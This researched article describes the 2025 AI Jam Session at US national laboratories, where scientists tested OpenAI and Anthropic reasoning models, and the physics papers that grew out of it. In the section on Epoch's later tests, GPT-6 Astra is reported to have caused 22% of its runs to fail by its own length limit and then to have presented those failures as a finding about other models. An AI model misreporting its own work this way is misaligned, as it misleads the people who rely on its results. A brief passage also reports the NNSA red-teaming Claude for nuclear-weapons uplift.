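# The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session of February 2025 at the US national laboratories

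## What the session was, who arranged it and who attended

The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session took place on Friday 28 February 2025 at nine national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE). Scientists spent the working day trying new artificial intelligence (AI) models from the companies OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own research. Despite the name, most counts made after the event put attendance at around 1,500.

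### The laboratories and the models

DOE has 17 national laboratories. The federal government owns or funds them, and contractors run them. UT-Battelle, for example, manages Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, in New Mexico, date from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Los Alamos and Livermore, in California, still design nuclear weapons and answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of DOE. Most of the other laboratories do mainly unclassified research for DOE's Office of Science and house equipment that few universities could afford, such as particle accelerators and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) puts the number of scientists at the laboratories at about 15,000.

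Besides Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Livermore, the hosts were Argonne (Illinois), Berkeley (California), Brookhaven (New York), Idaho, Pacific Northwest (Washington State) and Princeton Plasma Physics (New Jersey). Staff from the remaining laboratories could travel to one of the nine, but the host would not pay for the trip.

The laboratories wanted to try reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Unlike earlier chatbots, which began answering at once, a reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes at length, and can change its approach along the way. The extra steps take time and computing power, and they help most with mathematics, code and other problems where each step depends on the last. In its call for participation, Argonne National Laboratory (2025) described understanding how such models "may accelerate science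 more broadly" as a matter of national interest.

OpenAI's main offering was o3-mini, a small reasoning model that it had released in late January. *It's Time to Jam*, Plata and Yazak's account of the day for Brookhaven, reports that scientists there used o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini set to spend more effort on each answer, and o1 pro, a version of the older o1 that used more computing power. Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had launched that same week. Anthropic called it the first "hybrid" reasoning model, meaning that it could either reply quickly or take longer over a more detailed answer, as The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in 'AI Jam' with OpenAI, Anthropic* explained. Newer models have since replaced all four.

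The models a scientist could use depended on the site. Every participant was to have OpenAI's models. *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) reports that participants at Los Alamos had the newest reasoning models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Berkeley Lab (2025) treated Claude as an extra, with separate instructions for anyone interested in using it. Plata and Yazak write that Anthropic offered Claude to "several labs", and their examples from Brookhaven all concern OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models were therefore probably tested more than Anthropic's that day.

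### How the session came about

The first work that each company announced with the laboratories concerned dangerous uses of AI. Anthropic's began in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started to "red team" its model Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it misbehave to find out whether someone could use it to get help with nuclear weapons. The testing took place in a top secret setting, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. That November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that the testers had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that the pilot programme would run through February 2025. Anthropic did not publish the findings.

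OpenAI's work with Los Alamos followed in July 2024. They planned to test how much GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, would help people with laboratory work. Experts and novices would carry out standard tasks, such as growing cells or putting foreign genetic material into an organism, as harmless stand-ins for work that could be misused. OpenAI (2024) announced a "bioscience research partnership" and wrote at some length about speeding up science, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced an effort to make AI models safer and noted that earlier tests had found that ChatGPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" towards information that could lead to a biological threat.

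By the autumn the laboratories were also looking at what the models could do for research. Los Alamos published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on 16 October. Two weeks later, researchers from Livermore and Los Alamos visited OpenAI to discuss how reasoning models could advance science. On 1 November Argonne held a smaller pilot session with o1-preview. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) records that session as part of a method for judging AI models as research assistants. In December OpenAI staff went to Livermore to see the National Ignition Facility, the laser laboratory that first achieved fusion ignition.

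Registration for the full session opened on 17 January 2025, according to the application page, Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025). This was three days before Donald Trump took office as president, and before the release of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 30 January, OpenAI announced a formal agreement with the laboratories. OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a secure, classified network.

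The laboratories were taking applications for the session before anyone had announced the Venado agreement in January, so the agreement cannot have been the starting point, although talks about both may well have run side by side. The Hill nevertheless reported that OpenAI organised the session as part of that collaboration, and OpenAI later wrote that the event built on it. The laboratories planned the session under President Biden, and it went ahead under President Trump, whose energy secretary came to launch it. In November, Axios had written that it was unclear whether safety-testing partnerships of this kind would survive the change of president.

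OpenAI held 45-minute training webinars on 6 and 20 February, and Anthropic held one on 25 February, three days before the event. Applications closed on 18 February at Berkeley and on 19 February at Argonne.

### Who organised it

The organizations involved gave different accounts of who arranged the event. OpenAI wrote that day, in *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), that it and the laboratories had "organized" it together. Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* described the laboratories alone as "convening" it, with OpenAI and Anthropic supplying the models and other companies to follow at later sessions. Anthropic called the Jam the Department of Energy's (DOE's) event and said it was proud to take part. DOE named OpenAI as co-host alongside the nine laboratories and did not mention Anthropic in its statement, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event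 from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025).

News coverage that day was also inconsistent. The Hill credited OpenAI, while the trade outlet FedScoop updated its story, *With 'AI Jam,' Anthropic, OpenAI pursue work at US national labs*, to note that OpenAI and other companies were also part of the programme.

Judging by the practical arrangements, which are clearer than the credits, the laboratories convened the session, OpenAI was a partner in organising it, and Anthropic had a smaller role. Each host laboratory ran its own registration, chose who could come and provided the rooms. Laboratory leaders were also to review the record of the day before the companies received it. Besides supplying software, OpenAI trained participants in advance, had a slot near the start of Berkeley's timetable to give instructions, and sent staff to help, including Aaron Wilkowitz, who answered scientists' questions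 at Brookhaven. Anthropic offered a training session and access to its model.

### The people and their stated aims

OpenAI wrote in its follow-up account, *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"*, that Rick Stevens, an associate laboratory director at Argonne, "anchored" the day, but did not explain what that meant. Stevens also co-wrote *EAIRA*, which proposes learning about AI models from large numbers of researchers using them on their own problems. The Jam followed that approach on a much larger scale than the pilot session.

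Stevens joined a closed-circuit video discussion with Alex Carney, a senior researcher at OpenAI, and three colleagues from other sites. The notice for it, which Kim reposted on a personal blog in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI* (2025), lists the three as Prasanna Balaprakash of Oak Ridge, Court Corley of Pacific Northwest and Brian Spears of Livermore. All three led AI work at their laboratories. Corley, one of the main organisers at Pacific Northwest, welcomed participants there. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces* (2025), Corley said the purpose was to assess how well the new models "advance science and national security" and to find where they fell short.

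Spears described the aim more modestly, telling Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) that it was to give staff the models and help them learn what they could do with them and "what they can't yet do". Nicholson (2025) noted in *OpenAI Forum Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Breakthroughs* that by December 2025 Spears was also helping to direct the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI.

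Jason Pruet, director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, had welcomed the Venado agreement in January and spoke for the laboratory again after the Jam. Pruet said that, judging by "the energy in the room", the laboratories could use these technologies to "change the slope of progress in the country". Pruet has responsibility for the programme, and enthusiasm on the day is weak evidence for this forecast.

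The politicians who attended were at Oak Ridge, where Energy Secretary Chris Wright, newly in office, was making his first visit to the laboratory with Senator Bill Hagerty and Representative Chuck Fleischmann, both of Tennessee. Fleischmann chaired the House subcommittee that sets much of DOE's budget. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes the Jam as one stop on a day-long tour, between the Frontier supercomputer and a research reactor. Balaprakash met Wright and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, among the participants' tables, and both visitors addressed the room.

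"We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Wright said in DOE's statement, adding that the United States would win the global AI race under President Trump but first had to "unleash our energy dominance". At the press conference, Wright recalled the wartime race with Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb. Biefeldt (2025), in the local report *DOE Secretary Chris Wright visits ORNL*, wrote that American officials felt less sure of their lead because of the Chinese model DeepSeek, released that January. Much of the talk was about power supply, and Wright said that winning the AI race required winning "the energy race".

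The comparison described a national ambition, and the day itself had little in common with the Manhattan Project. Participants chose their own problems and could not bring questions that involved confidential or sensitive information. Berkeley's timetable ended the day at five o'clock. Wright also spoke about the scientists' work, telling those at Oak Ridge that the world would be very different in three to five years "because of what you're doing", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host 'jam session' to test AI models*.

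OpenAI reported that Brockman hoped AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective" in the coming years. The session could not have tested this, because no one set out to measure how fast the same scientists worked without the models. Anthropic wrote that AI could compress "decades of scientific progress into just a few years". It did not name any executive as taking part, and none of its executives appears in the accounts from DOE, OpenAI, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge or Pacific Northwest.

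### How many people came

Published attendance figures range from "nearly 1,000" to more than 1,600. The lowest come from reports written on the day of the event, when journalists probably had no better guide than its name. The Hill reported nearly 1,000, and FedScoop and Biefeldt reported about a thousand. The Department of Energy said more than 1,000, at one point including OpenAI employees as well as its own scientists.

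Later figures are higher. Livermore reported over 1,400 DOE scientists in its March 2025 newsletter. OpenAI revised its "over 1,000" to about 1,500, which Berkeley Lab also reported, and Plata and Yazak wrote of more than 1,600. None of them explained how they had counted, and the figures could differ simply because some included visitors and company staff.

Counts from five of the nine sites add up to about 970 people, so a total of nearly 1,000 for all nine must be too low. Livermore had over 300 participants, Los Alamos nearly 250 (including nearly 50 from Sandia), Berkeley about 200 (slightly more than the 180 it had planned for), Brookhaven more than 120 and Pacific Northwest more than 100. A total between 1,400 and 1,600 would leave roughly 430 to 630 for Argonne, Idaho, Oak Ridge and Princeton Plasma Physics together, which is plausible for four such sites. The safest figure is about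 1,500, a tenth of the 15,000 scientists that OpenAI counted at the laboratories.

Not all of the 1,500 participants were strictly scientists. The Los Alamos group included people from documentation and support services, and some managers took part at Pacific Northwest. People gathered at each site and video linked the sites, which fits both Oak Ridge's description of the Jam as a "virtual event" and Argonne's description of it as an in-person one.

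The participants were also all volunteers, not a cross-section of laboratory staff. The conditions in the call for participation were deep technical knowledge, a research question prepared in advance, previous experience with generative AI and a willingness to share the models' outputs. The hosts cannot have applied the condition about experience very strictly, since Ben Newton, a data scientist who came to Los Alamos from Sandia, reported not using large language models much. Even so, these conditions would mostly draw people who already had some interest in the tools, and colleagues who stayed away might have judged the same models more harshly.

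## What the scientists tried and what they reported

### The format of the day

Participants could work on their prepared questions alone or in teams of up to three. Argonne National Laboratory (2025) suggested teams so that people would not get stuck and could help each other observe how the models performed. OpenAI had explained in two webinars earlier that month how the day would run and how to structure a research question.

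At Berkeley, OpenAI gave instructions at 9:15, and participants began working with the models at 9:30. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory provided lunch so that people could stay focused, and work continued from 1:00 until 4:00. Participants spent the last hour writing up their analysis. They were to record their prompts and the models' answers.

That left five and a half hours with the models. OpenAI later counted more than 20,000 prompts on more than 4,000 research questions from about 1,500 scientists. The average question got roughly five prompts, which is not much for a research problem. Each person sent about 13 on average, or one every 25 minutes if the other sites kept similar hours, though any one laptop was probably busier because teams shared their prompts.

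The questions came from across the laboratories' work. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) mentions cybersecurity, power grids, difficult chemical conversions and soil microbe sampling. OpenAI's list included natural pesticides, weather prediction and nuclear forensics.

### Scores from two earlier trials

The laboratories have not published a common set of scores from the February session. The closest substitutes are two trials of o1-preview from autumn 2024, which used the same five criteria.

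Los Alamos ran a similar exercise before the Jam. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, while people from the laboratory were at a research meeting at the University of Michigan, and the news disrupted their agenda. The next day, almost twenty researchers agreed to choose a technical problem, try to solve it with the model and report back in five and a half days. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for 16 problems. Its first author, Jason Pruet, later spoke for Los Alamos about the Jam.

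Argonne's pilot session on 1 November was larger, and Cappello and colleagues recorded 180 conversations from it. Researchers worked on a problem of their own and then rated the experience from 1 to 5 on each criterion. They used o1-preview through Argo, Argonne's gateway to OpenAI's models. Argo added a standing instruction to act as a knowledgeable scientific assistant.

| Criterion | Argonne pilot session | Los Alamos study |
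|---|---|---|
| Importance of having such tools | 82% said "very important" or "critical" | All but one said essential or important |
| Productivity | 59% reported a noticeable or significant gain | Nearly all reported a significant gain |
| Strength as a colleague | 51% compared it to a PhD student or postdoc | Most compared it to a PhD or master's student, one to a postdoc |
| Quality of the solution | 50% said strong or exceptional | Strong or better for 40% of projects |
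| Novelty | 21% said notably novel or groundbreaking | Generally modest, with some exceptions |

(Cappello and colleagues print the productivity and colleague results under each other's labels, but the wording of the answers shows which is which.)

In both trials, people were more eager to have the model than impressed by the novelty of its ideas. The wording of the question about importance may explain part of the gap. People at Los Alamos were told to take into account the improvements they expected over the next few years. If Argonne used the same wording, its 82% partly reflects what people expected of later models.

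Pruet and colleagues wrote that they had not intended a rigorous or statistically defensible study, and that no survey design experts had helped with the scales. They considered the researchers' descriptions more informative than the scores. o1-preview solved a probability problem about random vectors on its first attempt, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed several hints and still did not finish. o1-preview also translated a piece of old code into a version that ran 240 times faster on graphics processors and gave the same answer. But in a control theory problem, it failed to account for uncertainties that changed over time, and it did not recover when the researcher pressed it.

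Some of the errors were hard to spot. In a fusion design study, o1-preview recommended a material partly because its higher X-ray emission would reduce early heating of the fuel, but higher emission would actually increase it. The researcher, who knew the field but was not an expert in it, warned that people could easily miss such mistakes at a glance. Another participant cut about a day of algebra for a quantum algorithm to about an hour, including checking the result. The study concluded that such gains depended strongly on how quickly a person could check the output.

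Argonne could not tell from five ratings which scientific skills o1-preview lacked, so Cappello and colleagues had a second AI model read the conversations. They first hand-picked 125 cases with a usable transcript and a problem hard enough to need PhD-level expertise. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether o1-preview could identify the variables in an experiment. It could also mark a criterion as not applicable. Its comments were too long to process all at once, so it summarised them in batches of 25 and then combined the summaries.

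The final summary listed o1-preview's strengths as broad knowledge, clear explanations and forming hypotheses. It listed the weaknesses as evaluating information critically, designing experiments, reasoning about causes and using evidence. Cappello and colleagues warn that these results need human validation, because language models can make things up and tend to assess outputs more favourably than human reviewers do. They also note that AI judges tend to favour longer answers and have limited ability to grade mathematics and reasoning, which were among the main things scientists wanted from o1-preview.

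Such sessions are one of four parts of Argonne's evaluation method. Two others are sets of fixed problems, one with multiple-choice questions and one with open answers or code. These are quick to repeat and can make models look much weaker than the ratings do. On SciCode, a set of 80 coding problems from real research, leading models of the time, including o1-preview, solved only 7.7% of the main problems. A main problem counts as solved only when every step and the combined program are correct, whereas a scientist in the pilot session could give a good rating to a useful but incomplete answer.

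The fourth part is the "lab-style" experiment, in which an expert works on one research problem with several models and assesses every response. Each attempt can take 4 to 12 hours. The method gives far more detail than a mass session, but Argonne had run only five of these experiments by the end of February 2025.

### Code

In the February reports, the most usable results came from writing code, though the amount of help varied widely. Russell Bent, an applied mathematician at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wanted a model of natural gas flow through pipelines that was suited to optimisation. He told the laboratory that the AI wrote code "that could be integrated directly into the codebase". He had built other versions himself and could compare the new one with them.

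Milinda Abeykoon runs an instrument at Brookhaven that measures how materials scatter X-rays. With the detector close to the sample, it captures a wide range of angles but squeezes the peaks together. Moving the detector back gives sharper peaks over a narrower range. Abeykoon wanted to combine the advantages of both by using measurements at a few distances to estimate the pattern at any distance. OpenAI's models helped produce an early script with promising results, but at the end of the day it still needed refinement and testing on synthetic and real data.

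Paul Baity, also at Brookhaven, had the most trouble with code. He works with G4CMP, an open-source program that simulates how vibrations and electric charges travel through silicon and other materials. Baity wanted to add quasiparticles, disturbances in a material that behave like particles. He chose the task because it was difficult but he could still check the result. The model quickly wrote the files that define the new particle, but it got the particle's spin wrong. It then could not work out which of the program's existing files should use the new definition, so Baity had to point it to them. Fixing errors took essentially the rest of the day.

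Baity did finish with code that modelled how vibrations and quasiparticles interact. He told Plata and Yazak that the AI model was useful for bare-bones code and minor errors, but that for moderately complex work, writing the prompts "likely takes as long". Bent's task had the advantage that many similar formulations had been published, while Baity's required the model to work out the layout of one specialised program before it could change it.

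### Literature and unsolved problems

Several participants found the models good at collecting and summarising existing work. Before asking for code, Bent asked for a summary of the academic literature on gas networks, and the model correctly identified many of the known formulations. Kipton Barros, who works on theoretical physics at Los Alamos, said such tools were a great way to learn quickly about areas outside one's own.

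Kuan-Chieh Hsu of Brookhaven asked the model for new solutions to a computing performance problem without giving it any data. "I didn't accomplish what I set to do," Hsu said, but the model "did super well" at gathering and summarising information. Hsu found it most helpful for small, well-defined tasks.

Liguo Wang and colleagues at Brookhaven's centre for imaging biological molecules asked the models about their own field. The models provided information that the group had not initially considered, but had none on some of the publications the scientists asked about. Wang suggested that giving models current research from specialised fields would make them more useful.

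The models did worse where there was little earlier work to draw on. Chuntian Cao and Deyu Lu of Brookhaven tried to improve a simulation of water's X-ray structure factor, which describes how water scatters X-rays and so how its molecules are arranged. They wanted to include information about where the electrons sit, hoping the simulation would then agree better with experiments. The model explained the usual calculation and produced the standard scattering values for individual atoms, which matched those in databases. Few studies had covered how to include the electron information, and Cao said the model "touched this topic but did not really solve it". She was not surprised, since nobody had solved the problem before, and said she might bring coding questions to another session.

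Dean Hidas, who works on the magnets of Brookhaven's X-ray light source, tested the models' limits more deliberately. After seeing that they could write useful tools, he gave them a series of related, increasingly difficult mathematics problems. The results varied between models. Some of the work could save him a lot of time, but the models could not yet handle the harder problems his group was working on. Weiguo Yin, another Brookhaven scientist, got further with an open problem, and that work led to physics papers.

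### Enthusiasm and reservations

The most enthusiastic remarks included little about particular results. Pruet based the prediction of faster national progress on the mood in the room. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the chemist Nancy Washton said, "As a scientist, I can do five times as much working with AI." She was speaking about her work in general and did not explain how she arrived at the figure. Her colleague Nathan Hodas said that the day had "won over a lot of AI skeptics". One of them may have been Bob Runkle, a manager who had been unimpressed by earlier AI tools but jumped to his feet to show Hodas a result. The laboratory's account does not describe the result.

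Washton helped guide AI training at the laboratory and Hodas led its work on generative AI, so both had reasons to want the day to go well, though that does not make them wrong. Carlos Soto, who leads a group on AI theory and security at Brookhaven, was much more cautious. He called the projects "early steps" and expected real advances as models improved and scientists learned to frame questions that suited the models. Barros thought the models were becoming more reliable as their reasoning improved, but said that reliability "remains a concern".

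Baity's verdict and Bent's favourable one deserve more weight than most because each described the task, the errors and the time it took. Together, they suggest that the models of early 2025 could save an expert time on a familiar kind of task, but could take up as much time as they saved when the expert had to supply the context piece by piece.

The accounts from Brookhaven, Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest together quote fewer than twenty of the roughly 470 participants at those sites. The laboratories chose whom to quote, and there is no way to tell how typical these people were.

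### What the session could not measure

Argonne's call for participation described the outputs as a "first-pass proxy" for the tools' potential impact on science, and the event's design could not support a much stronger claim. The participants were volunteers who chose their own problems, so a good result might be due to a convenient choice of problem as much as to the model's ability. There was no control group, so nobody can say whether Washton's "five times" was right or whether Baity would have finished sooner alone.

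A common scale would have allowed comparisons between problems and laboratories. Cappello and colleagues had already concluded from the pilot session that a few overall ratings gave too little information. They thought specially organised sessions could do better by recording which skills each prompt required and scoring every response separately. The laboratories have not published such scores for the February session.

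Even a correct answer can be misleading. Zhang and Li tested newer AI systems on 18 biology questions that came with the data needed to answer them (*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, 2026). Systems built on Claude got 95% right with the data and 83% right without it. Zhang and Li then edited the data in two ways, removing the evidence for the correct answer in one version and making it point to a different answer in the other. The score was 41% when they counted a correct answer only if the system also responded properly to both edits. Often the systems had apparently relied on what they already knew or had ruled out the other options.

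The same doubt applies to some of the successes in February. When Cao's model produced values that matched the databases, for example, it may have been repeating them. Argonne had tried to avoid this problem in one of its lab-style experiments by using a paper published only a few months earlier, which many of the models had probably not seen in training, but one of the models, Perplexity Pro, found the paper online.

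### How newer models compare

The models tested at the Jam are now nearly two years old. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested much newer ones on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the output by the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

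The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of its runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, although its own limit had caused them.

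A second round followed in November. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

The October scores are not comparable with Argonne's percentages. Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation and do not include laboratory science, and its graders checked finished work against a fixed list of requirements. The models also had to do much more themselves, including gathering context and using tools, while Baity had to show his model which files to change. Epoch had already dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

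## The physics papers that grew out of the session

The best-documented scientific results connected with the Jam come from Weiguo Yin, a theoretical physicist at Brookhaven who studies magnets. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze*, Yin says he knew that AI was good at data analysis but "was skeptical about what it could do in theoretical physics". A test at the Jam changed his mind, and he went on to use the same model, o3-mini-high, on a harder problem.

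### The test on 28 February

Yin gave the model one of his own manuscripts. A journal had received it on 11 February, after OpenAI released o3-mini, so the manuscript could not have been in the model's training data.

The manuscript is about a chain of spins, the tiny magnetic moments of electrons. In the Ising model, the simplest model of a magnet, each spin can point only up or down. Yin attached one extra spin to every spin in the chain. A coupling J favours neighbours along the chain pointing the same way, a second coupling Jab favours each attached spin pointing opposite to its partner, and a magnetic field h favours every spin pointing up. No arrangement can satisfy both Jab and the field, which physicists call frustration.

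The attached spins have the larger magnetic moment, and at low temperatures they line up with the field while the chain spins point against it. Above a crossover temperature, T₀, the chain spins flip to point along the field. A stronger J makes the flip sharper. A one-dimensional chain cannot have a true phase transition above absolute zero, but this crossover can come extremely close to one.

Yin (2026), in *Site-decorated model for unconventional frustrated magnets*, describes the test in an appendix. He asked the model to read the manuscript and redo the derivations. It confirmed all of them and found a simpler route to one, using a theorem about probability. For the equation that determines T₀, it first gave a lengthy expression. Yin then asked whether it could put Jab alone on the left-hand side and the two magnetic moments, μa and μb, on the right. After 25 seconds it produced this:

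tanh(−Jab/kT₀) = tanh(hμa/kT₀) / tanh(hμb/kT₀)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Yin's manuscript had a different version:

exp(2Jab/kT₀) = sinh[h(μb − μa)/kT₀] / sinh[h(μb + μa)/kT₀]

The two equations are equivalent. If t stands for the right-hand side of the model's equation, Yin's fraction equals (1 − t)/(1 + t), and solving for t gives the model's version. J appears in neither equation, so T₀ does not depend on how strongly the chain spins interact with each other. Yin lists this among the features the new version makes apparent, although his own equation already lacked J.

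Yin told Brookhaven National Laboratory that the result proved the AI "did its own math". The long first answer supports this, since a model that was only copying would have repeated the manuscript. However, the laboratory's account leaves out the follow-up prompt, which Yin based on the layout of his own equation. He and his colleague Alexei Tsvelik had also published an almost identical equation for a related magnet in 2024. The model did real algebra, but Yin contributed a lot to the elegance of the result.

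### The Potts chain

The larger result concerns the Potts model, in which each spin can take any of q values, which can be thought of as colours. The energy depends only on which spins match. With two colours, the model is the same as the Ising model.

In the chain that Yin solved, each spin interacts with its nearest neighbours with strength J1 and with the spins two places away with strength J2. A positive coupling lowers the energy when two spins match, and a negative one raises it. If J1 is positive and J2 is negative, the chain is frustrated, because spins two places apart must match if all nearest neighbours do, and their negative coupling then raises the energy.

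Physicists solved the two-colour chain in the 1960s. For three or more colours they could calculate the answer numerically but had no exact formula.

To predict how such a chain responds to heat, a physicist adds up all its possible arrangements, weighting each one by exp(−E/kT), where E is its energy. A chain of 100 spins with three colours has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements. The transfer matrix, a table of the factors by which each added spin changes the weight, makes the sum manageable by building the chain one spin at a time.

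A new spin interacts with the last two spins in the chain, so the matrix needs one row for every possible pair of colours at the end. With q colours, it has q² rows, which is 9 for three colours and 100 for ten. In a long chain, each added spin multiplies the total by the same number, λ, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. The free energy per spin is −kT ln λ, and properties such as the heat capacity follow from it.

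### How symmetry shrinks the matrix

The colours are interchangeable, so this sum depends only on whether the last two spins are equal. Let x = exp(J1/kT) be the factor for two matching neighbours and y = exp(J2/kT) the factor for two matching spins that are two places apart. There are five cases to count.

| Last two spins | Next spin | New last pair | Choices | Factor for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
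| Equal (a, a) | a | Equal | 1 | xy |
| Equal (a, a) | Any other colour | Unequal | q − 1 | 1 |
| Unequal (a, b) | b | Equal | 1 | x |
| Unequal (a, b) | a | Unequal | 1 | y |
| Unequal (a, b) | Any third colour | Unequal | q − 2 | 1 |

Adding up the cases gives a matrix with only two rows, whatever the number of colours:

| | New pair equal | New pair unequal |
|---|---|---|
| **Last pair equal** | xy | q − 1 |
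| **Last pair unequal** | x | y + q − 2 |

Its larger eigenvalue is

λ = ½ [xy + y + q − 2 + √((xy − y − q + 2)² + 4x(q − 1))]

As a check, setting J2 to zero makes y equal to 1. Both rows then become (x, q − 1), and λ becomes x + q − 1, the known result for a Potts chain with only nearest-neighbour coupling.

The small matrix has only two of the large matrix's q² eigenvalues, so the proof also requires that the largest be one of them. Adding spins two at a time makes every entry in the large matrix positive. The Perron–Frobenius theorem then guarantees that the largest eigenvalue has a single eigenvector, up to scale, with only positive entries. Swapping colours leaves the matrix unchanged, so it must also leave this eigenvector unchanged. The eigenvector must therefore have one value for all equal pairs and another for all unequal pairs, which is the form the small matrix describes.

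In *Exact Solution of the Frustrated Potts Model with Next-Nearest-Neighbor Interactions*, Yin (2025) uses x for the J2 factor and y for the square root of the J1 factor. He splits the weight of each neighbouring pair between two steps, which makes the matrix symmetric without changing its eigenvalues.

The formula makes the chain's behaviour easy to work out. When J2 is −1 and there are at least three colours, J1 determines the pattern of spins close to absolute zero. If J1 is above 2, the spins all match. If J1 is between 0 and 2, they form matching pairs, each a different colour from the pair before. If J1 is negative, every spin differs from the previous two, which with three colours forces a repeating pattern such as 123123. Yin compares this pattern to the stacking of charge stripes in a nickel oxide.

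For small numbers of colours, the region of matching pairs forms a dome when plotted against temperature and J1. The phase diagrams of unconventional superconductors also often contain a dome, and Yin suggests that the mechanism in his chain might be another way for one to form. The paper does not test that idea on a superconductor.

### What the model did and what Yin did

According to the papers, only the test with the Ising manuscript took place on 28 February. Yin writes that the test's success inspired him to try the Potts chain, and he dates the general solution to March 2025 in *Half-ice, half-fire-driven ultranarrow phase crossover* (Yin, 2026). According to Brookhaven's account, the AI solved the three-colour case "in only one day", which readers could easily mistake for the day of the Jam.

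Yin took the model through the three-colour case step by step. It wrote down the energy and the general expression for the transfer matrix correctly. When it wrote out the matrix in full, it got six of the 81 entries wrong, and Yin had to tell it that all six should be 1. After he prompted it, it identified the symmetry between the colours and used it to split the matrix into blocks, including the 2×2 block containing the largest eigenvalue. It then wrote code for the calculation in seconds, and the code needed little correction.

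The model could not extend the solution to an arbitrary number of colours. It produced no working code for the general case, and when Yin pressed it, it invented functions that do not exist in Mathematica, the software he was using. It also warned that the number of ways to rearrange the colours grows very quickly, from 6 with three colours to more than 3.6 million with ten. That is correct, but the solution does not require going through the rearrangements one by one.

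Yin noticed that the two-colour and three-colour cases both led to a 2×2 matrix. He realised that only the part of the matrix containing the largest eigenvalue mattered and worked out the proof for any number of colours, q. He then checked the formula against direct numerical calculations for matrices with up to 1,024 rows, which correspond to 32 colours.

Yin had already used this approach in 2024, when he used symmetry to reduce a 4×4 matrix for a ladder of Ising spins to a 2×2 one. The model's main contribution was to work through the three-colour algebra quickly enough for him to see the pattern. He told Brookhaven that the model's speed "made us dare to walk into it".

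### Publication and importance

*Physical Review B* published the Potts solution in a 2025 paper with "via AI bootstrapping" in the title. Brookhaven National Laboratory calls it the first paper to emerge from the Jam. The Ising manuscript was written before the session and came out in the same journal in March 2026.

Yin says in *Exact solution of the frustrated Potts model with next-nearest-neighbor interactions*, an abstract for an American Physical Society talk, that the problem had been unsolved in general for 50 years. The solution is simpler than that suggests, since its central step is a count of five cases. Much of the groundwork also existed already. In 1993 the physicists Glumac and Uzelac reduced the problem to numerical calculations with smaller matrices, including an effective 2×2 one. Yin's matrix also describes a simpler Potts chain in a magnetic field, which they had solved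 by 1994. Yin added an exact formula and a proof that the two chains are equivalent.

Yin and his employer make the strongest claims about the result's importance. Peer review is an independent check on the work, and the editors of Wolfram Community, a forum run by the makers of Mathematica, chose Yin's *AI-aided discovery* as a staff pick. No physicist outside the project appears to have published an assessment of the solution's importance to the field.

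One success among roughly 1,500 to 1,600 participants shows that an early-2025 model could help an expert produce publishable theory. The success rate is unknown because nobody has reported how many others tried something equally difficult and failed. Yin also had unusually good conditions, since he knew the method, could spot wrong entries in a matrix and could test the final formula by computer. Chuntian Cao also brought an unsolved problem to the Jam, but the model did not solve it.

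### Later papers and a scale for AI's contribution

Yin later wrote several more papers with AI and devised a scale to describe the AI's role in each. The levels run from one dan (1d) to nine dan (9d), modeled on the ranks in the board game Go. The definitions come from the 2026 paper on decorated Potts magnets, and the examples are all Yin's work.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
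| 1d, verified | Checks a finished draft and finds no errors | Final review of the September 2026 paper |
| 2d, validated | Rederives key results and improves their expression | Ising manuscript at the Jam |
| 3d, assisted | Codes, calculates or drafts on request | Ising paper as published |
| 4d, completed | Does all the detailed work from a human outline | Early work for the September 2026 paper |
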